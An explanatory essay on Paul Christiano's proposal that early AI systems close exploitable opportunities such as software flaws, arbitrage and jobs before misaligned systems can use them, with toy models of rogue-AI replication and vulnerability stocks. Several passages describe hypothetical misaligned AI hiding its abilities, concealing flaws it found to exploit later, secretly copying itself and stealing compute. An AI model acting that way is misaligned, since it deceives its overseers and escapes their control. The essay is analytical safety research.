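# Can early AI systems close the exploitable opportunities that later misaligned systems would use?

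## What opportunities would a misaligned AI exploit, and what would closing them mean?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. A *misaligned system* pursues some other goal. Many people in the field worry that a capable enough misaligned system would try to gain power over humans, since power is useful for nearly any goal. Most of their research is about how to train, test and supervise the system. A smaller line of thinking deals with the system's surroundings, which can make it easy or hard for the system to get the computers, money and cooperation it would need to gain power.

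An *exploitable opportunity* is a gain in money, access or influence that is open to whoever first has the skill or speed to take it. Examples include a server with a software flaw and a mispriced bond. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), Paul Christiano briefly suggests that trustworthy AI systems could use up such opportunities before a misaligned system got to them. Christiano, an alignment researcher, ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center at the time.

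### Why the surroundings matter

A working AI system is a large file of numbers plus the computers that run it. Some company owns or rents those computers, can read what the system produces, and can retrain it or turn it off. So a misaligned system may start out with great skill, but it owns nothing, and if it works openly against its operators, they shut it down. To last longer, it would have to become a *rogue system*, a misaligned system that acts outside its operators' control. The obvious way to do that is to get a copy of itself running on other machines. It could rent them if it had money and an account under a plausible name, or steal them if it found a way to break in. To gain more power, it would need more money, accounts and access, and at some point also people or robots that can act in the physical world.

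How far a misaligned AI gets depends partly on its ability and partly on the opportunities available to it. A toy calculation with invented figures shows how much the opportunities can matter. Suppose a rogue system has a hundred copies of itself on rented servers. Each copy costs 10 dollars a day to run and earns 15 dollars a day from remote work, and setting up another copy costs 50 dollars. Each copy has 5 dollars a day to spare, a tenth of the price of a new one, so the population grows by 10% a day. After seventy days there are about 79,000 copies. If other AI systems have bid down the price of the same work so that a copy earns only 11 dollars a day, growth drops to 2% a day, and after seventy days there are about 400 copies. If a copy earns only 10 dollars a day, it has nothing left to spend on new copies, and the population stays at a hundred.

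The rogue system is equally capable in all of these cases. A more capable one would earn more in the same market, so ability still matters. But because growth compounds, a modest change in the surroundings changed the result by a factor of two hundred.

Christiano grants that this approach has a limit. He thinks humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were already running on a server farm. Closing opportunities can therefore help only against systems that are strong enough to exploit weak spots in the world but too weak to succeed without them.

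### An alternative to the pivotal act

Christiano was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had just published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. One idea in dispute was the *pivotal act*, a single decisive action, made possible by powerful AI, that prevents anyone from building dangerous AI afterwards. Christiano says that in many of the versions Yudkowsky discusses, an AI lab gains overwhelming hard power and uses it for something fairly limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers.

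Christiano objects that a lab able to force one policy on the world could force any other, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their survival. He also thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard a covert takeover would be for a developer and how strongly governments would respond to the prospect. He admits that winning such a restriction through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he puts the chance of it well above the chance Yudkowsky gives to human survival.

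Christiano proposes many smaller contributions instead of the single act. Aligned AI can advance alignment research, help demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and reduce the risk by "consuming the 'free energy'" that an unaligned system might otherwise have used to grow explosively. No one contribution has to be decisive. A thousand organisations can each repair their own servers without power over anyone else, and completing only some of the repairs still helps if risk falls gradually as opportunities close, though people dispute that assumption.

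Christiano states the idea in only one clause, in a list of disagreements that he labels "Mostly stated without argument."

In a follow-up comment, he gave some examples of what he meant. One is for aligned AI to fill jobs that would otherwise be open to an unaligned system. Another is making computers really hard to hack, preferably through better defences, but in the worst case through an ecosystem in which an aligned AI quickly compromises any vulnerable machine. A third example is improving the physical technology of militaries or law enforcement so that a misaligned AI has no significant advantage over them. He also imagined AI systems helping people negotiate and enforce agreements that reduce access to destructive technologies, including powerful AI. He doubted that any developer would be in a position to gain overwhelming power, but said he would stand by the point even if one were.

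Closing an opportunity can mean different things. Making computers harder to hack reduces what a misaligned AI could steal. Having an early AI system take a job changes who gets paid for it, but the job still exists. Better police equipment only affects what happens when somebody attempts a crime.

The work also has to be finished before more dangerous systems arrive. It falls to *early systems*, meaning AI systems too weak to overpower humanity but useful for finding and closing opportunities. How long they have depends on *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from having large effects on the world to transforming it. Christiano expects takeoff to last years rather than decades and sees a real chance that it lasts only months. A bank that needs eighteen months to replace an old payment system could finish during a takeoff of several years, but not during one of several months.

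### What "free energy" means

In physics, free energy is the part of a system's energy that is available to do work. Christiano had used the term almost literally a year earlier, in the discussion after a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI progress would speed up. A commenter had asked why he modelled growth as hyperbolic, meaning faster than exponential, and he replied that there are two easy ways to get such growth.

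One way begins with a civilisation that has free energy in its environment. Even with no new technology, it can expand at a rate proportional to its size. If $f$ is its size, then

$$f' = f,$$

which is ordinary exponential growth: every doubling takes the same time. If the physical expansion also drives technological progress, the equation becomes

$$f' = f^{1+\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ depends on how quickly the returns to technology diminish. For any $\alpha$ above zero the doublings speed up. With $\alpha = 1$ each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and on paper the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, though a real civilisation would run into some other limit first.

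The other way doesn't require physical expansion. Christiano wrote that if returns to technology are good enough, improvements lead to further improvements and the equation is much the same.

He was talking about energy capture in economies, not about rogue AI systems, but the comment helps explain the later metaphor. By 2022, "free energy" is in quotation marks and covers anything a system could use to grow, so it is Christiano's name for the total of exploitable opportunities. The rented servers in the toy calculation followed the simple exponential equation, with a growth rate set by how much surplus their surroundings offered.

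The comment also points to a gap in the plan. Using up the opportunities limits growth that depends on exploiting the environment, but it does much less to limit growth from better technology, such as a system finding ways to run twice as many copies of itself on the same hardware. Christiano has a reason not to be too worried by this, since he expects AI to improve itself gradually, by doing research and development much as humans do, with no single threshold at which it takes off alone. Someone who expects sudden self-improvement will find the free-energy argument much weaker, even before examining any servers or markets.

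### Where the opportunities are

Software has the most developed vocabulary for these opportunities, and following one flaw from its discovery onward introduces most of the terms. A hospital's booking program might let patients upload documents without checking them properly, so that a specially crafted file makes the server run any command the sender chooses. This is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. As long as nobody who could fix the flaw knows about it, it is a *zero-day*, so called because the maker has had zero days to work on it. No fix exists, so the hospital cannot protect itself by installing updates promptly.

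Then a researcher finds the flaw and reports it. The maker writes a *patch*, a change to the program that removes the vulnerability, and the flaw gets a numbered entry, called a *CVE*, in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The hospital is still exactly as exposed as it was before, because a patch protects only the machines it is installed on. A count of CVEs includes only the flaws that people found and reported, so it gives little direct evidence of how many remain.

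In finance the standard example is *arbitrage*, profit from a price difference between two equivalent assets. If a share costs $100.00 on one exchange and $100.05 on another, a trader can buy on the first, sell on the second and keep the five cents, minus costs. Buying raises the low price and selling lowers the high one, so the gap closes as traders exploit it. Someone who replied to Christiano's comment concluded that an unaligned AI can make less money in a more efficient stock market, and can steal fewer computers when computer security is better.

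A system can also get money without exploiting a price gap. It can earn wages, as in Christiano's jobs example, or take poorly guarded assets, such as a cloud computing account with a guessable password.

A misaligned AI could also exploit *slack institutions*, which are organisations or bodies of rules whose loopholes, weak checks or slow responses leave gains for anyone who looks. For example, an agency might pay small grants on application and audit them a year later. A person could cheat it a few times, but a system that can write ten thousand plausible applications in an afternoon could empty the fund before the first audit. Some of this exploitation is legal, as when a careful reader profits from a badly drafted tax rule.

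### Removed, taken or guarded

People can mean quite different things by "closing" an opportunity. In the hospital example, the server still has its flaw and a rogue system is on its way.

When the hospital installs the patch, it *removes* the opportunity for everybody. No rogue system can get in that way, however capable or patient it is, and nobody has to keep guarding that way in. But the patch fixes only that one flaw. If the booking program has others, somebody has to find each one before anyone can remove it.

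Or suppose nobody installs the patch, and an aligned AI breaks into the server before a rogue system does and holds it. This is Christiano's worst case, and the opportunity is now *taken*. The server is still worth having, so the protection depends on the holder. A stronger system might push the holder out. Worse, the holder might turn out to be misaligned, in which case the effort to protect the world's weak machines would have put them under its control. Patches carry much less of this risk, since a sound patch keeps working whatever the goals of the system that wrote it.

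Jobs are a milder example of closing an opportunity by taking it first, and they show a further weakness of this approach: some opportunities recur and have to be taken again each time. If a firm already pays an aligned AI to do its bookkeeping this month, a rogue system can't get that work. But the work comes up again next month, and the rogue system can then offer a lower price.

In the last version, the opportunity is *guarded*. The flaw stays and nobody else holds the server, but the hospital has software that watches its network. When the rogue system gets in and starts copying files at three in the morning, it sets off an alarm and a technician disconnects the machine. Christiano's better-equipped police and militaries mostly belong in this category too. Guarding has a large advantage over patching because it can work against flaws nobody has found yet. An alarm on outgoing traffic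 can catch an intruder whichever flaw it used, including a zero-day. The weakness of guarding is that the alarm has to detect the intruder and someone has to act before the damage is done, so a guard that reliably stops this year's systems may fail against a quieter or faster one next year.

This affects how much weight to give any particular success. If early systems remove a flaw, a much stronger later system gains nothing from it. If they only guard it, the stronger system may still get through, and Christiano's proposal is supposed to help with stronger systems. Arbitrage is the convenient exception, because taking the opportunity also removes it. The trader who takes the five cents closes the price gap, so even a cleverer trader can't exploit it afterward.

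## Why might earlier AI get to them first, and why might it not?

Christiano never wrote his argument out step by step. It seems to need five premises:

1. A rogue system needs exploitable opportunities in order to grow.
2. Weaker systems can find and close most of those opportunities.
3. People who want the opportunities closed deploy such systems widely.
4. Closing the opportunities takes less time than the gap between early systems and dangerous ones.
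5. The early systems do this work faithfully.

Closing exploitable opportunities is useful whatever happens with AI, since a hospital with secure servers is also safer from ordinary criminals. But if a rogue system can grow without these opportunities, closing them won't stop it. If earlier, weaker systems can't reach most of them, they will fix the easy flaws and leave the hard ones, which a stronger system is good at finding. If the defences aren't widely deployed, a few rich companies will be well protected while everyone else remains as vulnerable as before. And if dangerous systems arrive early, some of the opportunities will still be open.

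If an early AI system is itself misaligned, using it to search for flaws would be more dangerous than not searching at all. For example, an AI that checks a bank's software needs access to that software, and often to the bank's network and accounts. If it has goals of its own, it can fix nine flaws, leave a tenth unreported and exploit it later.

Reach, deployment and time may each be only partly sufficient, and the fractions multiply. Suppose weaker systems can close 80% of the opportunities, the owners of 70% of those put the systems to work, and 60% of these owners finish in time. Then about a third of the opportunities close ($0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \approx 0.34$). That does little against a rogue system that needs only one way into one building, but it does more against one that pays for new copies out of its earnings. In the earlier toy calculation, cutting the surplus per copy by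 a third lowers growth from 10% a day to about 6.7%, which leaves about 9,000 copies after seventy days instead of 79,000.

### The case that earlier systems get there first

Most of the argument relies on self-interest, which is its main strength. People can close a price gap or hire a cheap AI bookkeeper without worrying about AI takeover, and companies already patch their servers to keep out thieves. Christiano applied similar reasoning to AI development in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated. He wrote that if someone can raise a sum $X$ to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising $X/2$ for one that could only transform it, since the investor would collect six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to military advantage, because a rival could have bought a fairly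 large one sooner for less money. So by the time any system could take over, many slightly weaker ones should already be in use and have taken much of what it would have exploited.

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* treats it as unlikely that a strong system could stay hidden until it was ready. Developers keep training AI systems to do things that look impressive, and this training selects hard against a system that holds back. People will therefore have seen an AI do something slightly less impressive before one can design molecular-scale machines. In the 2021 chat, Christiano made a similar argument about speed. If some system could explode in power within a day, he argued, then years earlier there was a system that could do it within a month, and the earlier system would have been the one to explode. If this is right, the first rogue system to try anything will be fairly weak,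 and closing opportunities can stop a system of that kind.

The case that earlier AI would do this work faithfully depends on being able to check the work. Christiano thinks that in almost every area of R&D it is much easier to verify a solution than to produce one. An engineer who could never have found a flaw can still run the attack against the patched program and see it fail. Developers can also train AI systems to object to one another's proposals, and keep searching until they find a system whose objections are compelling. Checking works well for a patch but less well for the search for flaws that preceded it, because no simple test shows that an AI has reported everything it found.

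One commenter expected the world to stay close to "an equilibrium with no free energy for powerful AI to harvest", a stronger claim than Christiano's. If each generation of AI promptly uses up the weaknesses it can reach, a new system finds only those its immediate predecessor couldn't reach, rather than decades of accumulated weaknesses. There may not be many if the generations are close together.

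### Does most of the technology bring some of the impact?

Yudkowsky thinks this picture depends on a bad intuition that an AI with 95% of a later system's technology should already have at least 10% of its effect on the world. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech", but they haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Similarly, no currency launched a year before Bitcoin had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

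Yudkowsky also uses the example of a nuclear pile. Each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the pile's behavior depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons per old one. A pile that starts with a thousand neutrons and has a factor of 0.999 will almost certainly have none left after ten thousand generations. A nearly identical pile with a factor of 1.001 will have about 22 million. Yudkowsky expects AI that improves itself to behave like this, doing little until some small advance takes it over the threshold.

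Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are. They should therefore pick up gains in usefulness as soon as they can, so usefulness should rise steadily. Yudkowsky replies that evolution still produced a small change to the chimpanzee design that made a huge range of new activities possible. He takes this to show that such changes exist, and that AI researchers may well find one before weaker AI has spread through the economy.

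Both have a point, but the free-energy argument only requires early systems to find flaws in code, spot mispriced assets and do paid work cheaply. They don't have to transform the economy or do a tenth of what a later system does. A system can be very bad at running a company and still be very good at reading a million lines of code, so the chimpanzee comparison is weak evidence about such narrow skills. It is a stronger objection to the idea that early systems could find every kind of opportunity, since a system with much broader understanding may see openings where nobody thought to look.

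The threshold can also work against a rogue population, which will shrink if its copies earn less than they cost. If they earn only slightly more, closing a modest share of the exploitable opportunities can turn growth into decline. But this can't stop an AI from redesigning itself on its developer's own computers, which is the threshold Yudkowsky mainly has in mind.

Even so, one of Yudkowsky's own illustrations includes a theft. A lab's AI improves itself, realises that it should hide its abilities from people, sets up a secret copy elsewhere on the internet, and steals computer chips to run experiments until it becomes superintelligent. If the chips are well defended, this plan gets much harder. Yudkowsky warns readers not to treat the story as the basis of his view, and he could easily write a version without the theft. But he'd then need the system to become superintelligent inside the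 lab without its developer noticing, which is a stronger assumption.

Another commenter pointed out that for Christiano's argument to work, useful abilities have to come before dangerous ones, and smooth progress doesn't guarantee that order. If an AI can break into banks a year before any AI can secure them, gradual progress only lets people see the problem coming.

An early AI might also hide its disloyalty. Yudkowsky grants that before an AI can hide its actions completely from its programmers, there will be one that can hide 95% of their meaning, though perhaps only two hours earlier. He expects that earlier AI to do nothing suspicious, because it doesn't want to get caught. Its operators would see good behaviour, give it more access and put it to work. A good record is therefore weak evidence for the premise that early systems are faithful, if a disloyal system would have produced the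 same record. Christiano partly answers this by pointing out that training can penalize an AI for hiding how capable it is, but an AI can do excellent work all year and still be waiting for a chance to act against its operators.

### Who gives permission?

In a discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that technology mostly no longer sets the pace of the economy. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day but then wait years for permission to sell it. Perfect machine translation would not remove trade barriers, because most of them have nothing to do with language. He imagined the company that ends the world using the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but ending the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car. He thought small amounts of cleverness fail in the economy and only amounts large enough to get round the rules succeed, as Bitcoin did where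 earlier electronic currencies had failed.

Christiano named things he expected AI to improve anyway: factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. He said some governments might refuse to let people build, but it would be odd if all of them did. But he thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people can't or won't use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI can do, and then one day change their minds.

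The same problem affects defence, because AI capabilities protect nobody until they are used, and a rogue system can act without approval. The importance of this problem depends on who has to agree. A trading firm can change its software tonight with one manager's approval, so bureaucracy will hardly delay the closing of price gaps. A bank needs agreement from its auditors, its regulator and several suppliers before it replaces a payment system. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strong for the bank but weak for the trading firm, and no single verdict on the deployment premise fits both cases.

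People may also have good reasons not to let even a trustworthy AI close some opportunities. Another reader of Christiano's post listed examples. Governments may not trust a supposedly aligned AI to secure their nuclear weapons systems. The only workable defence against self-replicating nanomachines might be other self-replicating nanomachines, which would spread across borders and harm wildlife, and the reader doubted that anyone would release them. Other opportunities, such as stripping the oxygen from the atmosphere, are of no use to any human, so a friendly AI wouldn't exploit them first. It could only defend against them, and defending may be far harder than attacking.

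This is a serious objection because it applies even if the early systems are brilliant and entirely loyal. Someone who agreed with it added that using up an opportunity of this kind might look a lot like a pivotal act, which Christiano wanted to avoid. His alternative still works for ordinary servers and jobs, since each owner can act alone, but it doesn't work for the nanomachines because one party would be imposing a drastic defence on everyone else.

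### Do markets take the profits first?

Christiano argues that if AI earns more and more money in the years before it becomes dangerous, investors will fund many firms whose AI systems compete for the contracts, trades and server time that a rogue system would seek. Yudkowsky doubted that AI would earn this money before it became dangerous.

He pointed to inventions that came from the edge of a large field. The Wright brothers' aeroplane owed little to general spending on travelling machines, and the first atomic pile was a small part of military research. When the AI company DeepMind built its Go-playing program, AlphaGo, plenty of companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of that size and backing was trying to build a system just like it. So trillions of dollars could go into AI while the system that ends the world is an odd prototype developed outside the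 mainstream. He said Christiano's view assumes a world without secrets, in which everybody knows the profitable path and is already on it, and that such a world would have had vaccine factories ready on the first day of Covid-19.

Christiano doubted that an odd prototype would leap ahead. He said leaps like AlphaGo's happen when a problem passes from individual programmers to a large lab, and even then they amount to a few years of progress. Once an industry has spent trillions on research, he argued, somebody has already found the easy gains. He also thought that if the world could end out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear out of nowhere too. As a test, he predicted that Codex, an early AI coding tool, would be worth under $10 million a year at first and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky answered that he would have no right to be very surprised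 if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky never agreed on a good bet to test their disagreement. Christiano came away thinking that Yudkowsky believes a world-ending model might appear suddenly but doesn't expect a hugely profitable one to, because rules and general sluggishness hold back profits. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that the world-ending system would also be the first to cross some threshold, such as true generality. That made the disagreement nearly impossible to test in advance. Christiano suggested watching for 10% growth in world output in a single year, but noted that Yudkowsky could not win that bet until the catastrophe had arrived.

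Where a dangerous prototype comes from matters less than it seems for exploitable opportunities. Ordinary commercial AI systems that hunt for software flaws and underbid each other for bookkeeping work leave fewer opportunities for the prototype, even if none of them is its ancestor. Yudkowsky says that pointing to the rest of the AI industry doesn't answer his argument, and he's right if the question is whether the prototype will exist. His view undermines the point about opportunities only if the industry's profits, and the deployment that goes with them, never arrive, or if the prototype is so capable that it doesn't need the money or the servers.

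### The weakest link, the great powers and the supply chain

The commenter who linked efficient stock markets and secure computers to Christiano's idea was enthusiastic about it, and still had three worries.

One is that an intelligent adversary chooses where to attack. A careless burglar who tries one window at random in a building with a hundred windows, 99 of them locked, has a 1% chance of getting in. A careful burglar tries them all and gets in every time. If $n$ weak points each close with probability $p$, independently of one another, then the chance that all of them close is

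$$p^n.$$

For $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$, that is only about 37%. To push it above 90%, each point has to close with a probability of about 0.999, which means the defenders must leave a tenth as many gaps. The commenter concluded that each unit of extra protection takes a lot of work.

Whether one remaining vulnerability is enough depends on what the attacker wants. One may be all it needs to steal a particular secret file. But a rogue system that wants to grow needs a lot of money and many machines, so the total number of vulnerabilities matters as well as the weakest one. If they were all equally valuable, closing 99% of them would leave it with 1% of the resources it could easily take. Computing power is less evenly spread than that, since one large data centre can be worth more than a million badly protected home computers. The concern about a single remaining vulnerability is therefore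 most serious for large, concentrated targets, whose owners can also best afford security.

Another worry is that nobody may have enough reason to pay for some defences. Great powers constantly spy on each other, so they have reason to build good computer security. But none of them wants to release a plague that kills everybody, so their rivalry gives them little reason to prepare for one. AI may also reveal kinds of attack that nobody has considered yet. The self-interest that makes Christiano's argument strong is missing in these cases. Governments could still pay for such defences directly, and some would come as a side effect. For example, an office that cleans its air to reduce influenza also gets some protection against a worse disease. To address the missing incentive, Christiano suggests that AI could help people negotiate and enforce limits on destructive technologies, but that depends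 on governments agreeing, which they often fail to do.

The last worry is that efficiency makes an economy brittle. Firms become more sophisticated largely by improving their returns in normal times, and they do this by dropping spare stock, spare suppliers and other habits that would help them through a disaster. For example, a hospital can save money by not keeping three months of supplies, but it will need them if deliveries stop. Christiano's argument is about gains a rogue system could collect rather than damage it could do, but a system that can stop deliveries can also demand something for restarting them. Using up market opportunities could therefore leave less money for a rogue system to take while making its threats more effective, and it is unclear from the argument which effect is larger.

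### How much time is there?

Christiano's remarks in 2021 allow a rough estimate. He guessed that around the time AI matches the human contribution in a field, it will take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as impactful. He also spoke of doubling times that shrink from twelve months to six to three. This is the accelerating case of the growth equation he had used for economies. If $x$ is the level of AI and

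$$x' = kx^2,$$

then, starting from a level $x_0$, the time left before the curve runs off to infinity is

$$\frac{1}{k x_0},$$

and the first doubling uses up half of it. With a first doubling of a year, the whole series $12 + 6 + 3 + \dots$ comes to 24 months. The bank that needs eighteen months to replace its payment system finishes just as the second doubling ends. If AI becomes dangerous after one doubling, the bank is six months late.

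The time could be shorter without any sudden jump in capability. A critic of Christiano's view proposed treating progress as the higher of two such curves, one for AI that helps research in mundane ways and one for AI designed for self-improvement. The second kind starts out behind. Suppose its feedback is four times as strong, so that $4k$ replaces $k$. When it catches up, the time left falls to a quarter of what it was, for example from 24 months to six. Capability doesn't jump at that point, but it starts growing faster, and a plan based on the old curve would allow far too much time.

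Yudkowsky expects much less time than that. He suggested that AI could go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month, or possibly an hour, and thought it made little difference which. He also doubts that caution at the leading labs would help much. In a separate discussion, he said that coordination among a handful of projects, or even among a handful of major governments unwilling to start nuclear wars over it, could not prevent someone else from building artificial general intelligence and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later". That difference matters for repairing servers, because a large organisation could install many patches in two years but would barely have time to schedule them in three months.

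An older guess by Christiano allows more time. A commenter quoted him as giving about a 15% chance of a singularity (runaway growth driven by AI) by 2030 and about a 40% chance by 2040.

AI systems already find software flaws and write patches, so the gap has begun. Those dates are only a rough guide to when it might close, since dangerous systems could arrive well before runaway growth. If the singularity comes after 2040, the bank could replace its payment system several times. If it comes by 2030, which Christiano gave about a one-in-seven chance, the bank has time for two replacements at most.

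Whether there is enough time therefore depends on the kind of opportunity. A repair that takes weeks fits even within Yudkowsky's three months, but one that takes five years is too long for both his two years and the 24 months of the doubling series.

Better AI also speeds up repairs, but only the parts that AI does. Suppose it takes 20 days to find a flaw and write the patch, and people need another 80 to test, approve and install it. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the total falls from 100 days to 82. This supports Yudkowsky's point about bureaucracy where committees do most of the work, since defence then falls further behind as AI improves. Christiano could still be right where AI can do nearly all of the work, because defence would speed up along with everything else.

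People could also widen the gap by delaying the dangerous systems while they keep using the weaker ones. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls refraining from building powerful AI a difficult policy problem. He says it requires a kind of cooperation between states that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller.

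## How fast does a stock of software flaws shrink when discovery speeds up?

Christiano's idea is easiest to quantify for software. If early AI systems find flaws ten times as fast as people do, how many are left for a misaligned system that arrives one or three years later? The answer is encouraging in the simplest model, but it gets worse when new flaws keep arriving, fixing takes time, and some flaws are much harder to find than others.

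Start with the *latent stock*, the vulnerabilities that exist in software and that nobody has found. Suppose a company's software contains 500 of them, no new ones arrive, and whoever finds a flaw fixes it at once. (All the figures for this company are invented.) Suppose also that every flaw is equally easy to find, at a rate of $r = 0.1$ a year, so that roughly a tenth of the remaining stock turns up each year. If $U$ is the latent stock and $U_0$ its starting size, then

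$$\frac{dU}{dt} = -rU, \qquad U(t) = U_0 e^{-rt}.$$

The stock decays exponentially, halving about every seven years. If AI speeds up the search by a factor of $k$, then $kr$ replaces $r$. With $k = 10$, the stock halves about every eight months, and 25 of the 500 flaws remain after three years, compared with 370 at the old speed.

### New flaws keep arriving

Companies don't leave their software alone for three years. They add features, update components and change settings, and all of this brings in new flaws. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, therefore adds an *introduction rate*, the number of new vulnerabilities per year from new code and changed systems. Faghani's full equation also subtracts flaws that disappear without anyone finding them, for example because the company retires an old program. Leaving those out, and writing $n$ for the introduction rate, the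 equation becomes

$$\frac{dU}{dt} = n - krU.$$

The stock stops changing when discoveries match arrivals, which happens at

$$U^* = \frac{n}{kr}.$$

Let $n$ be 50 a year. Without AI, the stock settles at $50/0.1 = 500$, which is why the company has 500 flaws to begin with. With $k = 10$ it settles at 50. On the way there,

$$U(t) = 50 + 450e^{-t},$$

so 216 flaws remain after one year and 72 after three.

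Faster discovery temporarily raises the number of flaws found each year, even as the number still hidden falls. On the day the AI starts work, the discovery rate jumps from 50 to 500 a year, and the company finds 334 flaws in the first twelve months. The latent stock falls by more than half in that time, but a manager who saw nearly seven times as many security flaws as the year before might well conclude that the software was getting worse. Discoveries then drop to 155 in the second year and 88 in the third, and eventually return to 50 a year, with a tenth as many flaws still hidden as before AI. Faghani calls the early surge a "transient discovery shock" and distinguishes it from the later steady flow of discoveries, which new flaws sustain.

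The floor is proportional to the introduction rate $n$. If $n$ doubles to 100, the stock settles at 100, and the AI would have to search twenty times as fast as people did to bring it down to 50. No finite search speed brings the stock to zero, but the speed-up cuts the average time a new flaw stays hidden from ten years to one.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

So far this section has assumed that every fix is instant. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that AI moves the bottleneck from finding flaws to checking them, repairing them and shipping the fixes, because those steps still use scarce human time. They think the problem is especially bad in open-source software, where AI can multiply the reports but doesn't automatically supply more maintainers or money.

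Under the cost formula, cheaper AI alone does little to lower the cost of confirming a vulnerability. Suppose an AI writes a bug report for $1, an expert spends an hour checking it at $100 an hour, and one report in five describes a real vulnerability. Each confirmed vulnerability then costs $505, and would still cost $500 if the AI's work were free. Making the reports more accurate would save far more, because experts would check fewer false ones.

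Now suppose the company can fix 100 flaws a year. That was twice what it needed before AI. With AI, discoveries start at 500 a year, and the company builds up a *backlog* of vulnerabilities that people have found but not fixed:

| End of year | Found that year | Still hidden | Backlog | All unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 1 | 334 | 216 | 234 | 450 |
| 2 | 155 | 111 | 289 | 400 |
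| 3 | 88 | 72 | 278 | 350 |
| 5 | 55 | 53 | 197 | 250 |
| 9 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The backlog peaks at about 290 after 2.2 years and takes about nine years to clear. The last column falls by 50 every year because, while there is a backlog, the company fixes 100 flaws a year and gains 50 new ones. Faster discovery doesn't change that rate, so an AI that searched a hundred times as fast as people would also leave 450 unfixed flaws after one year.

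At first, a twofold speed-up would reduce the stock nearly as much as a tenfold one, because it would keep the fixing team almost fully busy. It would leave 455 flaws after a year. After nine years, however, the twofold search would leave about 290 flaws and the tenfold search 50, because the slower search would no longer find enough flaws to keep the team busy.

Doubling the introduction rate is much worse here than it was when fixes were instant. If $n$ rises to 100 just as the AI arrives, the company gains as many flaws as it fixes, and the total stays at 500 indefinitely. The AI still cuts the hidden flaws to 100, but the other 400 remain in the backlog. If $n$ rises any further, the total grows without limit. In the original example, doubling the fixing capacity to 200 makes the total fall by 150 a year instead of 50, and the backlog clears in under three years.

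Murphy and Stone (2025) note in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that some fixes introduce new flaws. If one in ten does, the company's 100 fixes a year add ten extra flaws, and the total falls by 40 a year rather than 50.

Unlike a hidden flaw, a flaw in the backlog is one the company can act on before fixing it, such as by disconnecting the server or watching it closely. But a rogue system that does its own searching can find a flaw whether or not the company has listed it, so the last column matters most for assessing that threat. A leak of the list would create a further problem.

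### Faghani's simulated company

Faghani built a simulation in which a backlog of unfixed findings helps attackers spread through a company. It covers 260 connected systems over 70 time steps, and AI speeds up discovery by factors from 1 to 10. Each system starts with its own number of flaws and has its own fixing capacity. When findings arrive faster than staff can sort them, the sorting gets worse, so dangerous flaws wait behind minor ones. A break-in at one system can spread to its neighbours, more easily if they have many unfixed findings.

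Faghani tried three kinds of network and averaged 24 runs for each setting. Faster discovery led to larger backlogs, more compromised systems and less time before attackers held a fifth of the network, weighted by importance.

Much of this result follows from the model's assumptions, which weakens it as a warning against speeding up discovery. In Faghani's equations, the danger to a system comes from its backlog of known, unfixed flaws and from its compromised neighbours. Flaws that defenders haven't found add nothing. Finding a flaw therefore increases the modelled risk until the flaw is fixed, and an AI that finds more flaws than the company can fix is bound to raise it. That might be reasonable if attackers mostly learn about flaws from published reports, but it doesn't fit a rogue AI that can find its own zero-days.

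Faghani also compared defences on a network where a few hubs have most of the connections, with discovery eight times as fast. Doubling the fixing capacity gave a risk score of 0.657 and a backlog of 0.330 flaws per system. Segmentation, which puts barriers between systems and here made every link 60% weaker, gave a risk score of 0.828 and a backlog of 0.883. Using both brought the risk down to 0.623, only a little better than doubled fixing alone. On a separate measure of how far break-ins spread, the network scored 0.838 with no defence, 0.790 with segmentation and 0.587 with doubled fixing.

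In the results table for this hub network, faster fixing works much better than segmentation, although Faghani's abstract emphasises that segmentation can work better in networks with hubs. The table doesn't settle which one a real company should buy, since nobody knows whether doubling the fixing team costs as much as weakening every link by 60%. Under every defence, the simulated attackers take a fifth of the network in about two of the 70 steps, and a compromised system never recovers. Faghani used synthetic data and treats the results as a check on how the model behaves, which seems right. The useful part for Christiano's argument is the equation for the stock of flaws.

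### What if some flaws are much harder to find?

The equation still assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which makes the calculated stock shrink much faster than it otherwise would. Results from *fuzzing*, an older automated method that runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes, are good evidence against this assumption.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how the results of fuzzing grow with computing power. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. To estimate what more machines would achieve, they rescaled the clock, so that an hour on one machine counted as half an hour on two. This assumes machines share their discoveries instantly, so it underestimates the computing power that large-scale fuzzing needs.

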